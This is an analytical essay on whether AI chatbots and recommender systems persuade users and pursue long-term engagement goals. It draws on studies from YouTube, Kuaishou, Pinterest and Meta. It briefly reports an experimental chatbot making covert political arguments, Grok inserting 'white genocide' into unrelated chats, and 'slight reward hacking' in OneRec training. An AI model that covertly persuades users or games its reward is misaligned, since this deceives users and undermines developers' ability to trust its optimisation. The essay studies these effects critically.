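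The chatbot rarely made its covert arguments. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the topic come up. But rarity explains only part of the result, since people who got more of the arguments were no more persuaded. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it. The experiment could overstate or understate how persuasive such a chatbot would be. The researchers picked an issue on which people should be easy to persuade, but they also told the chatbot to be restrained, and a determined company might not do that.

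### Starting a conversation and scrolling a feed

Chatbot users usually choose the subject themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for September 2026, which show that about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude involved elections or voting. If that share applied to all chatbot time, the average American adult's 16 minutes a day would include about five seconds on elections or voting. Politics, policy and social issues combined, at 5.75%, would take up just under a minute.

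A feed can put a subject in front of people who never asked about it, but the covert chatbot struggled to do this. After five weeks, only a third of the treated group had come across basic income, so Velez and colleagues in effect added something like a recommender. They put an economics story in each user's personalized news digest and suggested topics on the home page. Exposure then rose to 60% in three weeks.

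This supports the view that reach matters a great deal. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues that a message's total effect depends on how many people see it as well as on how far it moves each of them. The importance of reach would explain why *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds strong results in studies but no evidence of AI persuasion outside them. But a feed lacks much of what makes conversation persuasive. It cannot answer objections, and it is mostly limited to what other people have posted.

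People return to their feeds every day, so repetition might make up for the weak effect of individual posts, but this is very hard to test. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) estimated that one short article or video clip can affect opinions for up to a week. They concluded that an experiment able to detect effects building up over many exposures would need an unrealistic number of participants. The chatbot results cannot establish the political effects of feeds, which need their own field experiments.

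### Where the two merge

Feeds and chatbots are already starting to overlap. Meta, which runs the largest feeds, launched an AI agent called Muse in August 2026, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have set up accounts for it. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A chatbot that raises its own topics does part of what a feed does, though Grok did it so clumsily that it was widely noticed. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that political campaigns are also trying out AI text messages, in which the campaign starts the conversation.

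ChatGPT now carries ads (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*), which gives OpenAI some of the same reasons as social media companies to want more of people's time. Developers also train chatbots partly on users' approval, which creates a separate incentive to please them. Rijo reports OpenAI figures showing that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests, while requests for advice overtook writing. Advice is an obvious opportunity to sell something, and Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* with 2,012 people choosing a book. Between 22% and 61% picked a sponsored title, depending on how the experiment promoted it, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

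## Goal-directedness and reinforcement learning for long-term user value

The argument's second premise is that recommenders are goal-directed, which by definition includes pursuing later effects. A system that pursues only the next click does not meet this definition, even though it can take up billions of hours of people's time a day. People who worry about recommenders usually have in mind a system that would give up a click today to bring someone back next month. Companies have built such systems, but fewer than the premise suggests, and some systems that use the same family of algorithms optimize only for the current video.

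### What would make a recommender goal-directed

A model that only predicts clicks is not goal-directed, because it doesn't choose actions, though other software may act on its predictions. Given a user and a video, it outputs the probability of a click, such as 0.03, and training makes these probabilities more accurate. The correct output is still 0.03 even if the video would make the user leave the app permanently.

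A myopic ranker puts the predictions into a value model and shows the items with the highest scores. It therefore chooses items for their expected effect, but only on the response to the current recommendation. If two videos draw the same immediate response but one makes people delete the app a week later, the ranker scores them equally. It has a goal in a thin sense, as a thermostat does, but it does not meet the part of the definition that concerns later effects.

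A policy is the rule a system uses to choose what to show, given what it knows about the user. If training maximizes total reward over many visits, the policy can learn to avoid videos that drive people away, provided the data include enough people who left. It makes sense to call such a system goal-directed, but only over the period its reward covers. For example, if the reward covers four hours of viewing, training doesn't account for the policy's effects over the rest of the year.

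A long-term policy need not plan. Rohin Shah doubted Vendrov and Nixon's claims because most of these systems seemed to repeat what had worked before, and his doubt applies here too. When a request arrives, a long-term policy usually computes a score learned from past users without considering what this user might do next. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov et al., 2026) describes an exception built at the Russian company VK, a music recommender that can simulate a listener's future responses and pick the track with the highest predicted total reward. More simulation led to higher predicted totals, but the predictions came from a model of listeners, and the researchers worked only with recorded listening data.

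A company can also pursue a long-term goal with a myopic ranker. Instagram's automated search keeps the value-model weights that raise sessions, so the company and its software select for return visits even if no single model does. This process is slower and cruder than a long-term policy because it can only identify which settings work over the length of a test.

Myopic systems seem to be the norm. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), Google researchers Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz wrote that "most practical recommenders of any import" make local, myopic choices that significantly harm users' long-term interests. By "local" they meant that the system ignores how a recommendation to one person affects everyone else, including creators whose future videos depend on finding an audience. Matveev and colleagues (2026) still described immediate feedback as the typical target. *Long-term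 User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), a Pinterest paper, reports a shift toward long-term engagement and retention.

### How reinforcement learning values a return visit

In reinforcement learning, the state is the information the system has about the user, the action is what it shows, and the reward is a number that measures how well the action turned out. In the VK system, the state is a person's listening history and the action is the next track. The reward is 1 for a like, plus up to 0.1 depending on what fraction of the track the person played.

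Training aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the current reward counts and the policy is myopic. The VK researchers set it to 0.9, so a reward ten tracks later counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

The same sum shows why return visits are so valuable to a platform. Suppose a feed holds a user for a certain number of minutes a day, and each day there is a fixed chance that the user comes back the next day. If someone who misses a day never returns, the expected total is

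value = daily minutes ÷ (1 − chance of returning)

Suppose a feed keeps a user for 30 minutes per session, and the user has a 0.80 chance of returning after each session. The expected total is 30 ÷ 0.20 = 150 minutes. A feed with 27-minute sessions and a 0.85 chance of return has an expected total of 27 ÷ 0.15 = 180 minutes. A ranker trained to maximize total time over the long term would pick the second feed, while a myopic ranker, which maximizes only the current session, would pick the first.

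| Expected minutes by the end of | 30 minutes, 0.80 | 27 minutes, 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 30 | 27 |
| Day 3 | 73.2 | 69.5 |
| Day 5 | 100.8 | 100.1 |
| Day 6 | 110.7 | 112.1 |
| All days | 150 | 180 |

The better feed has fewer total minutes for the first five days, so a company that compared totals after a five-day test would launch the wrong one. A surprisingly small increase in the chance of return can also offset a loss of daily viewing. At 27 minutes a day, a return chance of 0.82 would match the first feed, so two more percentage points of return make up for losing a tenth of the daily viewing. The formula is crude because real users skip days and come back, but it explains why companies try to train for retention despite the difficulty.

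### YouTube's early experiments

YouTube's best-documented attempts to use reinforcement learning for long-term user value are several years old and may be a poor guide to its current system. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the many models that picked candidate videos for a separate ranker. A neural network summarized the user's history as the state, and the policy assigned a probability to each of millions of videos. Training used the REINFORCE algorithm. It added up the reward over the 4 to 10 hours after the user responded, then made each rewarded video more likely in similar states, in proportion to that total. The reward reflected various user activities, and a video that nobody clicked received no reward.

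The training data was skewed toward the videos that older recommenders tended to show. In a simulation by the YouTube team, ten videos are worth 1 to 10 points, and the old system showed the worst one ten times as often as the best. Plain REINFORCE then learns to show each video in proportion to its points multiplied by how often the old system showed it. The best video gets a weight of 10 × 1 = 10, while a 5-point video that the old system showed six times as often gets 5 × 6 = 30, so the new policy shows the 5-point video three times as often as the best one.

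Off-policy correction fixes this by giving each logged example a weight:

weight = new policy's chance of showing the video ÷ old policy's chance of showing it

The correction gives larger weights to videos that the old system rarely recommended, and in the simulation the corrected policy finds the best video. But it then puts nearly all its probability on that one video, which is wasteful on a page with room for many. A further "top-K" correction stops raising a video's probability once the video is likely to appear on the page, which leaves room for other good ones.

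The team tested these changes one after another on live users, each for several days. Training on data from slightly randomized recommendations, which 5% of users received, raised viewing time by 0.07%. Off-policy correction had no significant effect on viewing time, though people watched 0.53% more videos. The top-K correction raised viewing time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these gains do not add up to a total, because each new version became the control for the next. More importantly, the new and old versions in each test used the same reward, so the tests show the value of correcting biased data but did not measure the value of looking further ahead.

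Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, tested that more directly. Their method, SlateQ, estimates the long-term value of a whole list of videos. Treating every possible list as a separate action is hopeless, since even 20 videos make 1,140 different sets of three. SlateQ assumes that a user picks at most one video and that only the picked one affects what happens later. This gives

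value of a list = sum of (chance the user picks the video × long-term value of the video if picked)

The system learned a video's long-term value by adding the video's immediate engagement to the estimated value of the user's next homepage visit. It discounted future value more heavily when the gap between visits was longer, and counted only value within a fixed number of days.

On the YouTube homepage, the team replaced the ranker's estimate of immediate engagement with this long-term estimate and kept the same network architecture and inputs. For three weeks, a small share of users got the new version while a control group kept the production ranker. Sessions in the test group had consistently and significantly more engagement time. The paper shows the size of the gain only in a chart, but the experiment's design makes it the clearest evidence from YouTube that a longer horizon changes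 what a recommender achieves.

### Rewarding the return itself

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, trained a policy directly on user retention. The main training signal is the time between a user leaving the app and opening it again, and the policy is trained to make that time as short as possible.

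Eight models predict the user's responses to each candidate video, such as watch time, likes and comments. For each request, the policy sets the value model's eight weights, one per prediction and each between 0 and 4, using the person's age, gender, location and recent behavior. The weighted sum of the predictions ranks the candidates, and the user gets the top six.

A critic network estimates the total waiting time that will follow from a given state and set of weights, and an actor network learns weights that reduce it. Each later session counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, so a gap fourteen sessions ahead counts about half as much as the first. A second critic estimates watch time and interactions. The researchers gave both critics equal weight, so the system still partly optimizes for immediate engagement.

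The researchers had to handle three problems with the signal. News and social events affect when people return, so they divided each gap between visits by a predicted gap to reduce the noise. Heavy users come back quickly whatever they see, so the researchers trained separate policies for heavy and light users. The reward arrives hours or days later, after the policy has changed, so in training they gave less weight to examples that the current policy had moved away from.

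In the live test, the team randomly assigned users to the new policy or to a common automated search for good ranking weights. After more than 100 days, the new policy had raised app opens by 0.450%, daily users by 0.2%, one-day retention by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063%. These changes are small, but Kuaishou treats a 0.01% improvement in retention as statistically significant. Part of the gain may come from adapting the weights to each request, which the automated search presumably does not do. A simulation in the same paper isolates the effect of looking ahead. Counting future sessions, with a discount factor of 0.9, cut the average time to return by 2%, from 2.001 days to 1.961.

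### Faster signals in place of retention

Whether people come back is a slow signal, so Wang and colleagues at Pinterest looked for behavior within a visit that predicts it and that ranking models could train on instead. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became regular users, active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers trained a model on hundreds of thousands of examples to predict from one day's behavior who would become a regular user. It performed moderately well, ranking a person who would become a regular user above one who would not about 65% to 70% of the time.

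Depth of engagement predicted regular use better than volume did. Saving images and following a chain of related ones predicted regular use, while engaging lightly with many topics predicted the opposite once the researchers adjusted for how much people had seen. Pinterest calls such a chain a "rabbit hole", a term that here doesn't imply extreme content. The new rewards therefore add up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation within the session, giving less weight to later ones. They also penalize images that people open and abandon in under a second. In live A/B tests, these rewards improved engagement and retention-related metrics, and Pinterest now uses them in its home feed, search and notifications.

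The researchers acknowledge that their chain from deeper actions to longer sessions to faster returns is observational, so it may not be causal. People who save many images may have been about to become regulars anyway, and nudging others to save more would not necessarily bring them back. The live tests are better evidence that the rewards work, but they don't show which step in the chain produced the effect.

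### OneRec and reward without foresight

In 2025 Kuaishou began using reinforcement learning differently, to train a generative recommender called OneRec. The system recommends an existing video by generating a short code for it, one piece at a time, much as a language model generates text. Developers first train it to imitate what the older system showed, then use rewards to improve on that. *OneRec* (2025) describes the first version, which raised total watch time by 1.21% without training on preferences and by 1.68% with it in a test on 1% of the main page's traffic.

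The larger version in Zhou, Deng and colleagues' *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) takes its reward from a "preference score". A neural network computes this score by combining predictions of clicks, likes, watching and other responses, adjusted to the individual user. Training proceeds in steps:

1. The model generates a group of candidate videos for one user.
2. The reward network scores each candidate.
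3. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average.
4. It raises the probability of the candidates above the average and lowers the others, with a limit on how strongly it can push a candidate down.

This is reinforcement learning, and it resembles the way developers train language models to reason. But the reward concerns one video at a time, so OneRec is still myopic by the test of the two videos. Matveev and colleagues observe that such training aligns the generator with the ranker and does not optimize long-term reward.

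Zhou and colleagues tested OneRec for one week, with 5% of traffic in the experimental group. When the reward network was also used to select among OneRec's candidate videos, time in the app rose by 0.54% on Kuaishou and 1.24% on its Lite version. More than half of that gain came from replacing stale recommendations, because Kuaishou reuses results from earlier requests at busy times and OneRec took over part of this traffic. The gains were 0.20% and 0.55% relative to a control group that always got fresh results.

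*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward based on what users actually did. The system compares how long a person played a video with how long the same person played others of similar length. Videos in the top quarter of a training batch get +1, a "dislike" gets −1, and everything else gets 0. In another one-week test on 5% of traffic, this version raised time in the app by 0.467% and 0.741% over the first OneRec. According to the report, its rules link short-term and long-term results but don't let the model optimize long-term value directly.

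The choice of reward greatly affected how much people commented but had little effect on how long they spent in the app. On the main Kuaishou app, training on the preference score raised comments by 15.5% and time spent by 0.27%, while training on play time raised them by 0.9% and 0.30%. When a separate group of users got all their recommendations from the new model, views of newly posted videos fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on Lite. This drop was unintended and could hurt the platform later if new creators give up, the kind of effect that a myopic reward leaves out.

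Other companies have since trained generative recommenders with rewards, generally over short horizons. JD trained one for its shopping feed, and for rarely seen products clicks rose by 16% and transactions by 13%, according to *GenRec* (2026). Taobao updated its search suggestions daily using rewards based on click rates, and seven-day retention rose by 3.73% in a thirty-day test of the whole system, according to *AIGQ* (2026). That increase is far above the other retention figures and may reflect a narrower group of users. Still, it suggests that a system can improve retention without being trained for it, if better immediate choices make people want to come back.

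In its later work, Kuaishou also considers retention when deciding what to launch, but trains the model on signals that arrive sooner. *PIT* (2026) measures improvements over the production baseline, OneRec-V2, by time in the app and a seven-day retention metric. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) adds separate components for watch time, sharing and new videos. In a seven-day test on the company's Brazilian app, usage time rose by 0.37% and the number of users who returned after seven days rose by 0.19%.

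### Why horizons stay short

Part of the reason is that off-policy correction gets harder with every step. Valuing a sequence of recommendations properly requires multiplying the weights for each step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the combined weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a single user's data can dominate the training. The YouTube team therefore kept only the weight for the current step and capped it at about 20. Raising the cap to about 148 cut viewing time by 0.52%. Matveev and colleagues kept the weights for several steps and got higher estimated rewards, but they also had to limit the number of steps.

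Logged data also make it hard to evaluate a new policy before real users try it, because the logs cover only what the old policy showed. Researchers can fill the gaps with a model of users, but that model is trained on the same logs and may be wrong about how users would respond to anything the old policy didn't show.

Live tests avoid this problem, but most of those above lasted a week or a few weeks. In the Kuaishou retention test, the gains grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply until about day 100. A one-week test would have missed most of the effect. Running every test for three months would slow development a lot, so companies have a practical reason to prefer changes that show results quickly.

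The number of possible actions also makes the problem harder, and each method handles it differently. SlateQ estimates each video's value separately, and the Kuaishou policy chooses only eight numbers. OneRec generates codes for videos, but after reinforcement learning, more than half of the codes it generated matched no video. Zhou and colleagues added a reward for valid codes, which raised the share of valid codes to 95% and increased time in the app by 0.13%.

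Finally, a stronger optimizer exploits more of the flaws in its reward. In one OneRec experiment, a change in training raised the predicted reward by 5.61% but time in the app by only 0.04%, which the team attributed to "slight reward hacking". *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) similarly reports that training toward a reward model produced no significant gain in clicks or dwell time. A later version that limited updates to more reliable examples raised dwell time by 0.23%. Optimizing over a longer horizon would not remove this problem, since a prediction about next month is usually less reliable than one about the next minute.

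### Better service or deeper dependence

A longer horizon should reduce clickbait. A misleading thumbnail gets a click now, but a disappointed viewer may not come back, so training a policy to value return visits should discourage it. In the SlateQ simulation, the policy trained for the long term recommended items of much higher quality than the myopic policy did, and sessions grew longer as a result. The researchers had designed the simulated users to stay longer when quality is high, so the result shows that the method can find this pattern where it exists. Facebook's year-long notification test, in which an early gain in engagement turned into a loss, suggests that real users sometimes behave this way. A policy with a long enough horizon would have sent fewer notifications.

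But people also return out of habit, boredom or fear of missing out, and these returns earn the same reward. Cai and colleagues treat retention as a reflection of satisfaction, but their objective always favors a quicker return. Someone who reopens the app after ten minutes because they couldn't stay away scores better than someone who had a good time and comes back the next evening. Pinterest's rewards have a milder form of this problem. They favor long sessions and quick returns, but saving a recipe is at least a sign that the person found something useful.

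Notifications make the ambiguity worse because they let a platform prompt the return visits it then counts. Kuaishou has also built a generative recommender for notifications. *HGenPush* (2026) reports that the first version raised daily users by 0.126% and the notification tap rate by 0.998%. The people who responded presumably include some who were glad to hear about a new video and some who were interrupted while doing something else.

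The two feeds in the worked example have the same ambiguity, because 27 minutes and a return chance of 0.85 don't show whether the second feed is more worthwhile or more habit-forming. Long-term reward is an improvement because it removes the incentive to disappoint users, but it leaves the incentive to make leaving difficult and may add an incentive to change what users want. The Kuaishou test measured app opens, daily users and retention, which can't distinguish satisfaction from compulsion.

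The average effect was small. A 0.450% increase means that someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it one extra time about every 22 days. But an average can hide a larger effect on a few people. The researchers trained separate policies for heavy and light users but published their live results for all users combined. Dependence is an unlikely explanation if the extra visits came mostly from people who had rarely used the app, but much more plausible if they came from people who were already opening it all day.

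## Company reports that better recommendation models raise engagement

The reinforcement-learning experiments at YouTube and Kuaishou mostly changed viewing time or return visits by less than 1%. Meta has reported much larger gains to its investors. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg credited better recommendations with 5% more time on Facebook that quarter and 10% more on Threads, Meta's rival to X. These claims bear directly on the argument's third premise, that more computation improves recommenders and that better recommenders change behavior. But Meta has a reason to impress investors and reveals little about how it measured the gains.

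### Meta's figures since mid-2025

The calls include both estimates of the effect of ranking changes and figures for overall growth. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li credited ranking improvements with a 10% lift in time on Reels, Instagram's short videos. A lift is meant to isolate the effect of the new ranking. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li reported that time on Instagram had grown by double digits in a year. That growth includes the effects of everything else that changed during the year.

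Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) gives both lifts and growth figures. For the third quarter of 2026, *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Li on the lift in Reels time, and AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings* summarizes the growth figures. Meta does not describe the tests behind its lifts, so "lift" in the table means only that Meta credited the change to its own improvements, presumably based on A/B tests.

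| Quarter | Reported change | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | Facebook time +5%, Instagram time +6% | Lift | Meta's July 2025 call |
| Q3 2025 | Facebook time +5%, Threads time +10% | Lift | Meta |
| Q3 2025 | Instagram video time up more than 30% | Year-over-year growth | Meta |
| Q4 2025 | Views of unpaid Facebook posts +7%, Threads time +20% | Lift | Meta |
| Q4 2025 | US Reels watch time up more than 30% | Year-over-year growth | Meta |
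| Q1 2026 | Instagram Reels time +10%, Facebook video time in the US and Canada +9% | Lift | Meta |
| Q1 2026 | Facebook video time worldwide up more than 8% | Quarter-over-quarter growth | Meta |
| Q2 2026 | Instagram sessions +0.15% from one Reels release | Lift | Meta |
| Q2 2026 | Instagram time up by double digits, Facebook video time +9% | Year-over-year growth | Meta |
| Q3 2026 | Instagram Reels time up more than 4% | Lift | Hutchinson |
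| Q3 2026 | Time per user up by double digits on Instagram and more than 20% on Threads | Year-over-year growth | AlphaSense |

A percentage lift in Reels time raises total Instagram time by a smaller percentage. EMARKETER's *Meta Q3 earnings surge as Instagram drives ad growth* put Reels at half of all time on the app in late 2025. A 10% lift in Reels time would add about 5% to the total, and a 4% lift about 2%, if none of the extra time came from other parts of Instagram. For someone who watches 15 minutes of Reels a day, 4% is 36 seconds. If each of Instagram's 2 billion daily users gained 36 seconds, the total would be 20 million hours a day.

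In Kuaishou's published tests, the two generations of OneRec together raised time spent by about 1% in the main app and 2% in the Lite version. Meta's larger lifts of 5% or 10% probably combine many launches in a quarter, whereas each of Kuaishou's tests covered one system. Meta's apps may also have had more room to improve, especially Threads, which launched only in 2023.

### Longer histories, language models and scaling

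Some of the added computation goes into processing more of each user's history. According to Meta, a simpler ranking architecture made Instagram's models more efficient to scale up in late 2025, which allowed them to use longer histories. In early 2026 the company doubled the length of the histories it uses to train them and recorded more detail about each interaction. Longer histories help the models detect occasional interests. Someone who watches climbing videos every few weeks may have none among their last hundred videos but a clear pattern in their last few thousand.

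Language models also help with new content, because a recommender that learns only from behavior has little information about a video until people have watched it. Meta told investors that by mid-2026 a language model was processing every public Reel and Feed post on Instagram and labeling it by features such as topic and tone. The ranking models can use these labels before a post has collected many responses. By then, more than half of the recommended posts in Instagram Feed were less than a day old, over twice the share a year earlier. Meta also credits faster infrastructure for getting new posts to people sooner, so the language model may explain only part of the increase.

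The Reels gain of late 2026 came partly from a new model architecture. Hutchinson reports that Li told investors it ranks sequences of Reels instead of judging each one independently. Such a model can in principle learn that a video works better after one clip than after another. This goes a little beyond the myopic ranking that most platforms use, though a sequence of Reels still covers far less time than a user's next month.

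Companies link extra computation to changes in behavior most explicitly in advertising. In late 2025 Meta doubled the number of processors it used to train GEM, its main model for ranking ads, and adopted a new architecture for learning from user histories. The two changes together raised ad clicks on Facebook by 3.5%. Meta reported only the combined figure, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from the added processors. A second system sends a request to a model that uses more computation when a purchase looks likely. Meta extended it in early 2026 to purchases and other actions outside its apps, and conversion rates rose by 1.6%.

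Meta's most direct statement about scaling came in July 2026, when Li said the company had continued training a large model on recommendation data and had observed "healthy scaling laws in the process". Meta did not give a curve, a range of model sizes or a metric. The scaling laws may well describe prediction error, as those for Meta's ad models did, rather than time spent.

The model was also still a research project. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), Li described early validation of a recommender built around a language model. Meta's current systems largely identify a post by an ID that carries little information about its content. The new system would use a more descriptive code, so that a model could infer why the post might interest someone. Meta hopes eventually to replace the separate retrieval and ranking stages with one model that generates recommendations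 directly, much as OneRec does. The gains in the table came from earlier systems, so the July statement does not explain them, but it is evidence about how much further recommenders might improve.

Zuckerberg went further in April 2026, telling investors that Meta was seeing an increasing return in how much it could improve engagement. The table can neither confirm nor refute this, because the lifts do not rise steadily and they measure different things from one quarter to the next. Meta also does not disclose how much computation its recommenders use. Its capital spending reached $31.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but the infrastructure it paid for also trains and runs Meta's language models. Testing the premise properly would require plotting engagement against the computation used for each version of the recommender, and Meta has not published such a chart.

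### How small releases add up

Li called the Reels release of mid-2026 Meta's largest single ranking improvement to date, and it raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. A person who opens the app ten times a day would open it one extra time about every 67 days. But a platform makes many releases, and their gains multiply:

total growth = (1 + gain per release)^(number of releases) − 1

At a gain of 0.15% per release, 64 releases produce about 10% growth (1.0015⁶⁴ ≈ 1.10). Without compounding, it would take 67 releases, so with gains this small, nearly all the growth comes from the number of releases.

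It would be remarkable for 64 releases to each match the record gain of 0.15%. Reaching 10% would take between 145 and 318 launches if the gains were the size of those in the three Instagram launches that Chen and colleagues described. A company that constantly tests changes could do that over several years. It may soon need fewer people to do so, because Meta already uses AI agents to test ranking changes and reported more launches from them in the first half of 2026. But small gains add up only if they last and if each release adds a new improvement rather than repeating an earlier one.

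Total time is the number of sessions multiplied by their average length, and a release can change both. If a person opens Instagram ten times a day for three minutes each, a 0.15% rise in sessions with no change in length raises daily time by 0.15%, or less than three seconds. If each session also becomes 1% longer, daily time rises by about 1.15%. Meta said the record release did particularly well on time spent and reshares but gave no figures for either.

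This may explain how Reels time can rise 10% in a quarter when the best single release barely changed how often people open the app. If so, better ranking mostly keeps people watching once they open the app and does much less to bring them back. Even Kuaishou's retention policy changed return visits by only a fraction of a percent.

### Other causes of the growth figures

A well-run A/B test rules out most outside causes of an increase in engagement, because news events and new users affect both groups equally. Without such a test, growth in engagement over a year could come from those causes instead of a better model.

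New users, the most obvious alternative explanation, can account for only part of the growth. Meta's daily users across all its apps rose by 3% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If total time spent on a service grew by 10% while its users grew by 3%, time per user would have grown by 6.8%. Instagram's user count may have grown faster than Meta's total, but the figure that AlphaSense reports for Instagram is per user, and it grew by double digits. New users could explain that growth only if they used Instagram unusually heavily.

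The effect of the shift toward video on engagement is harder to separate from the effect of better ranking. People spend longer on a video than on a photo, so an app that replaces photos with videos may gain viewing time even if its ranking stays the same. But ranking also contributes to the shift, because a recommender that optimizes for watch time will tend to favor video.

Meta has changed much about its products besides its recommendation models. It said that AI dubbing into local languages was already increasing time spent on Instagram in late 2025, and that hundreds of millions of people were watching translated videos every day. Dubbing uses AI, but it raises engagement by making more videos understandable, without improving the ranking model. Threads added direct messages in the same quarter in which Meta credited ranking with a 10% increase in time spent there. Meta attributed the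 7% increase in Facebook views to a mix of ranking and product work.

According to Li, video time on Facebook in mid-2026 grew by 9% worldwide and by more than 10% in the United States and Canada. Meta credited ranking improvements for the North American growth but did not claim that they explained the worldwide figure, although they presumably contributed elsewhere too.

### Quarterly lifts against yearly growth

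If the reported lifts are accurate and lasting, they should show up in yearly growth. The figures for Threads are hard to reconcile. Meta credited the changes it made in the last quarter of 2025 with a 20% lift in time spent, and time per user grew by "over 20%" in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That one quarter's changes would then account for nearly all of the year's growth, even though Meta kept improving the app for three more quarters.

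Facebook has a similar gap. Ranking changes in early 2026 increased video time in the United States and Canada by 9%, and in the next quarter video time there was a little over 10% higher than a year earlier. That leaves growth of about 1% from everything else over those twelve months (1.10 / 1.09 ≈ 1.01).

There are several possible reasons. New users of Threads may be less keen than the early ones, which would pull down the average even if ranking worked as well as Meta claims. The lifts may also fade as the novelty wears off or as later changes undo them, as the gain from one of Instagram's value-model terms did. Or use might have fallen without the improvements. An A/B test compares the new ranking with the old one over the same period, so a 9% lift could be real even in an app that was otherwise losing users to TikTok. In that case, better models would have a large effect on behavior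 that hardly shows up in the totals.

Launching only the changes that test well can also inflate reported lifts. Suppose that tests have a margin of error of 0.02 percentage points, like Instagram's tests of sessions, and that chance alone produces a larger difference in 5% of tests, half of them favorable. Then 1,000 changes with no effect would produce about 25 apparent winners. A team that launched all 25 and added up their results would report a gain of at least 0.5% that did not exist. Companies can catch this error by keeping a small group of users on the old version for the whole quarter and comparing them with everyone else at the end. Meta does not tell investors whether its quarterly lifts come from such a comparison. But false winners could not plausibly produce a 10% lift, because it would take about 500 of them at 0.02 points each.

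Meta also chooses which figures to announce. For Facebook, it featured a lift in total time in the second and third quarters of 2025, then a lift in views, then a lift in video time in two countries, and then yearly growth in video time. For Threads, it reported a lift in time for two quarters in a row, then gave no time figure in its prepared remarks for early 2026. Each number may be correct, since a public company risks lawsuits if it misleads investors, but readers see the best available metric each quarter and cannot follow one metric through all six quarters. The calls also leave out launches that failed. Averaging the announced lifts would therefore overestimate what a typical quarter of work on a recommender achieves.

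### Where the extra time comes from

More time on one product can mean less on another from the same company. Reels may take time from Instagram's photo feed, and a person who spends longer on Threads may spend less time on Instagram. If Reels made up half of the time spent on Instagram, a 10% lift in Reels time would raise the app's total by 5%, but only by 2.5% if half of the lift came from other parts of the app. The 2025 lifts for Facebook and Instagram covered each whole app, so they are more informative than the later figures for Reels, though they could still include time that moved from one app to the other.

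Some of the added time probably comes from competitors. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that total time on Facebook and Instagram in the United States had grown by double digits over the year. S&P Global's surveys, however, found that Americans' daily time on social media as a whole fell between 2023 and 2025. The periods do not match exactly, but both findings could be true if Meta was taking time from other platforms. Such a shift would matter much more to Meta's shareholders than to a person who replaced half an hour of TikTok with half an hour of Reels.

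Growth also cannot continue at this pace for long. A gain of 5% every quarter compounds to 21.6% a year. At that rate, a person who now spends 30 minutes a day on Facebook would spend 80 minutes after five years and three and a half hours after ten. Well before that, the extra minutes would have to replace sleep, work or television, which people give up less readily than they switch between apps. Recommenders could keep improving while time spent levels off, so a plateau would be weak evidence that the models had stopped getting better. Rapid growth now is also weak evidence of how good they will eventually become.

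### Engagement gains and influence over people

Even after these discounts, the claim that better recommenders change behavior holds for time spent. Meta and Kuaishou both credit better recommendation systems with more time in their apps, and Kuaishou's published tests compared randomly assigned users. Meta reports larger gains but documents them less well. Ranking as a whole has a bigger effect than any one upgrade, since people used Facebook and Instagram less when researchers switched it off. It is much less certain how much of the gain comes from computation rather than from fresher posts and better data.

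Meta said improvements to its ad systems raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions, such as purchases, by 15.7% in the second quarter of 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results*, reports that the company attributes these gains largely to better matching. Meta's systems now consider a wider range of products for each person and draw on more of that person's history.

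An ad system can raise conversions without persuading anyone, for example by showing running shoes to people who were already about to buy them. Meta sells advertisers a feature that optimizes for incremental conversions, meaning those that would not have happened without the ad. This feature is useful only because some conversions that follow an ad would have happened anyway. According to Meta, the newest version in late 2025 produced 24% more incremental conversions than its standard method.

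Time spent is ambiguous in the same way, since it can rise whether a recommender finds an interest the user already had or creates a new one. None of Meta's announcements includes a measure of what users believed or wanted before and after.

A recommender can also influence people without changing engagement figures. Suppose a platform replaces ten minutes of football in a person's daily feed with ten minutes of political commentary, and the person watches for just as long as before. Time spent stays the same, but the change could matter far more than an extra 36 seconds of Reels. Meta launched a change of this general type on Instagram for its effect on the mix of content, even though sessions were flat. A company could therefore change what millions of people see and have no engagement gain to report to investors.

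## Whether maximizing engagement rewards changing what people want

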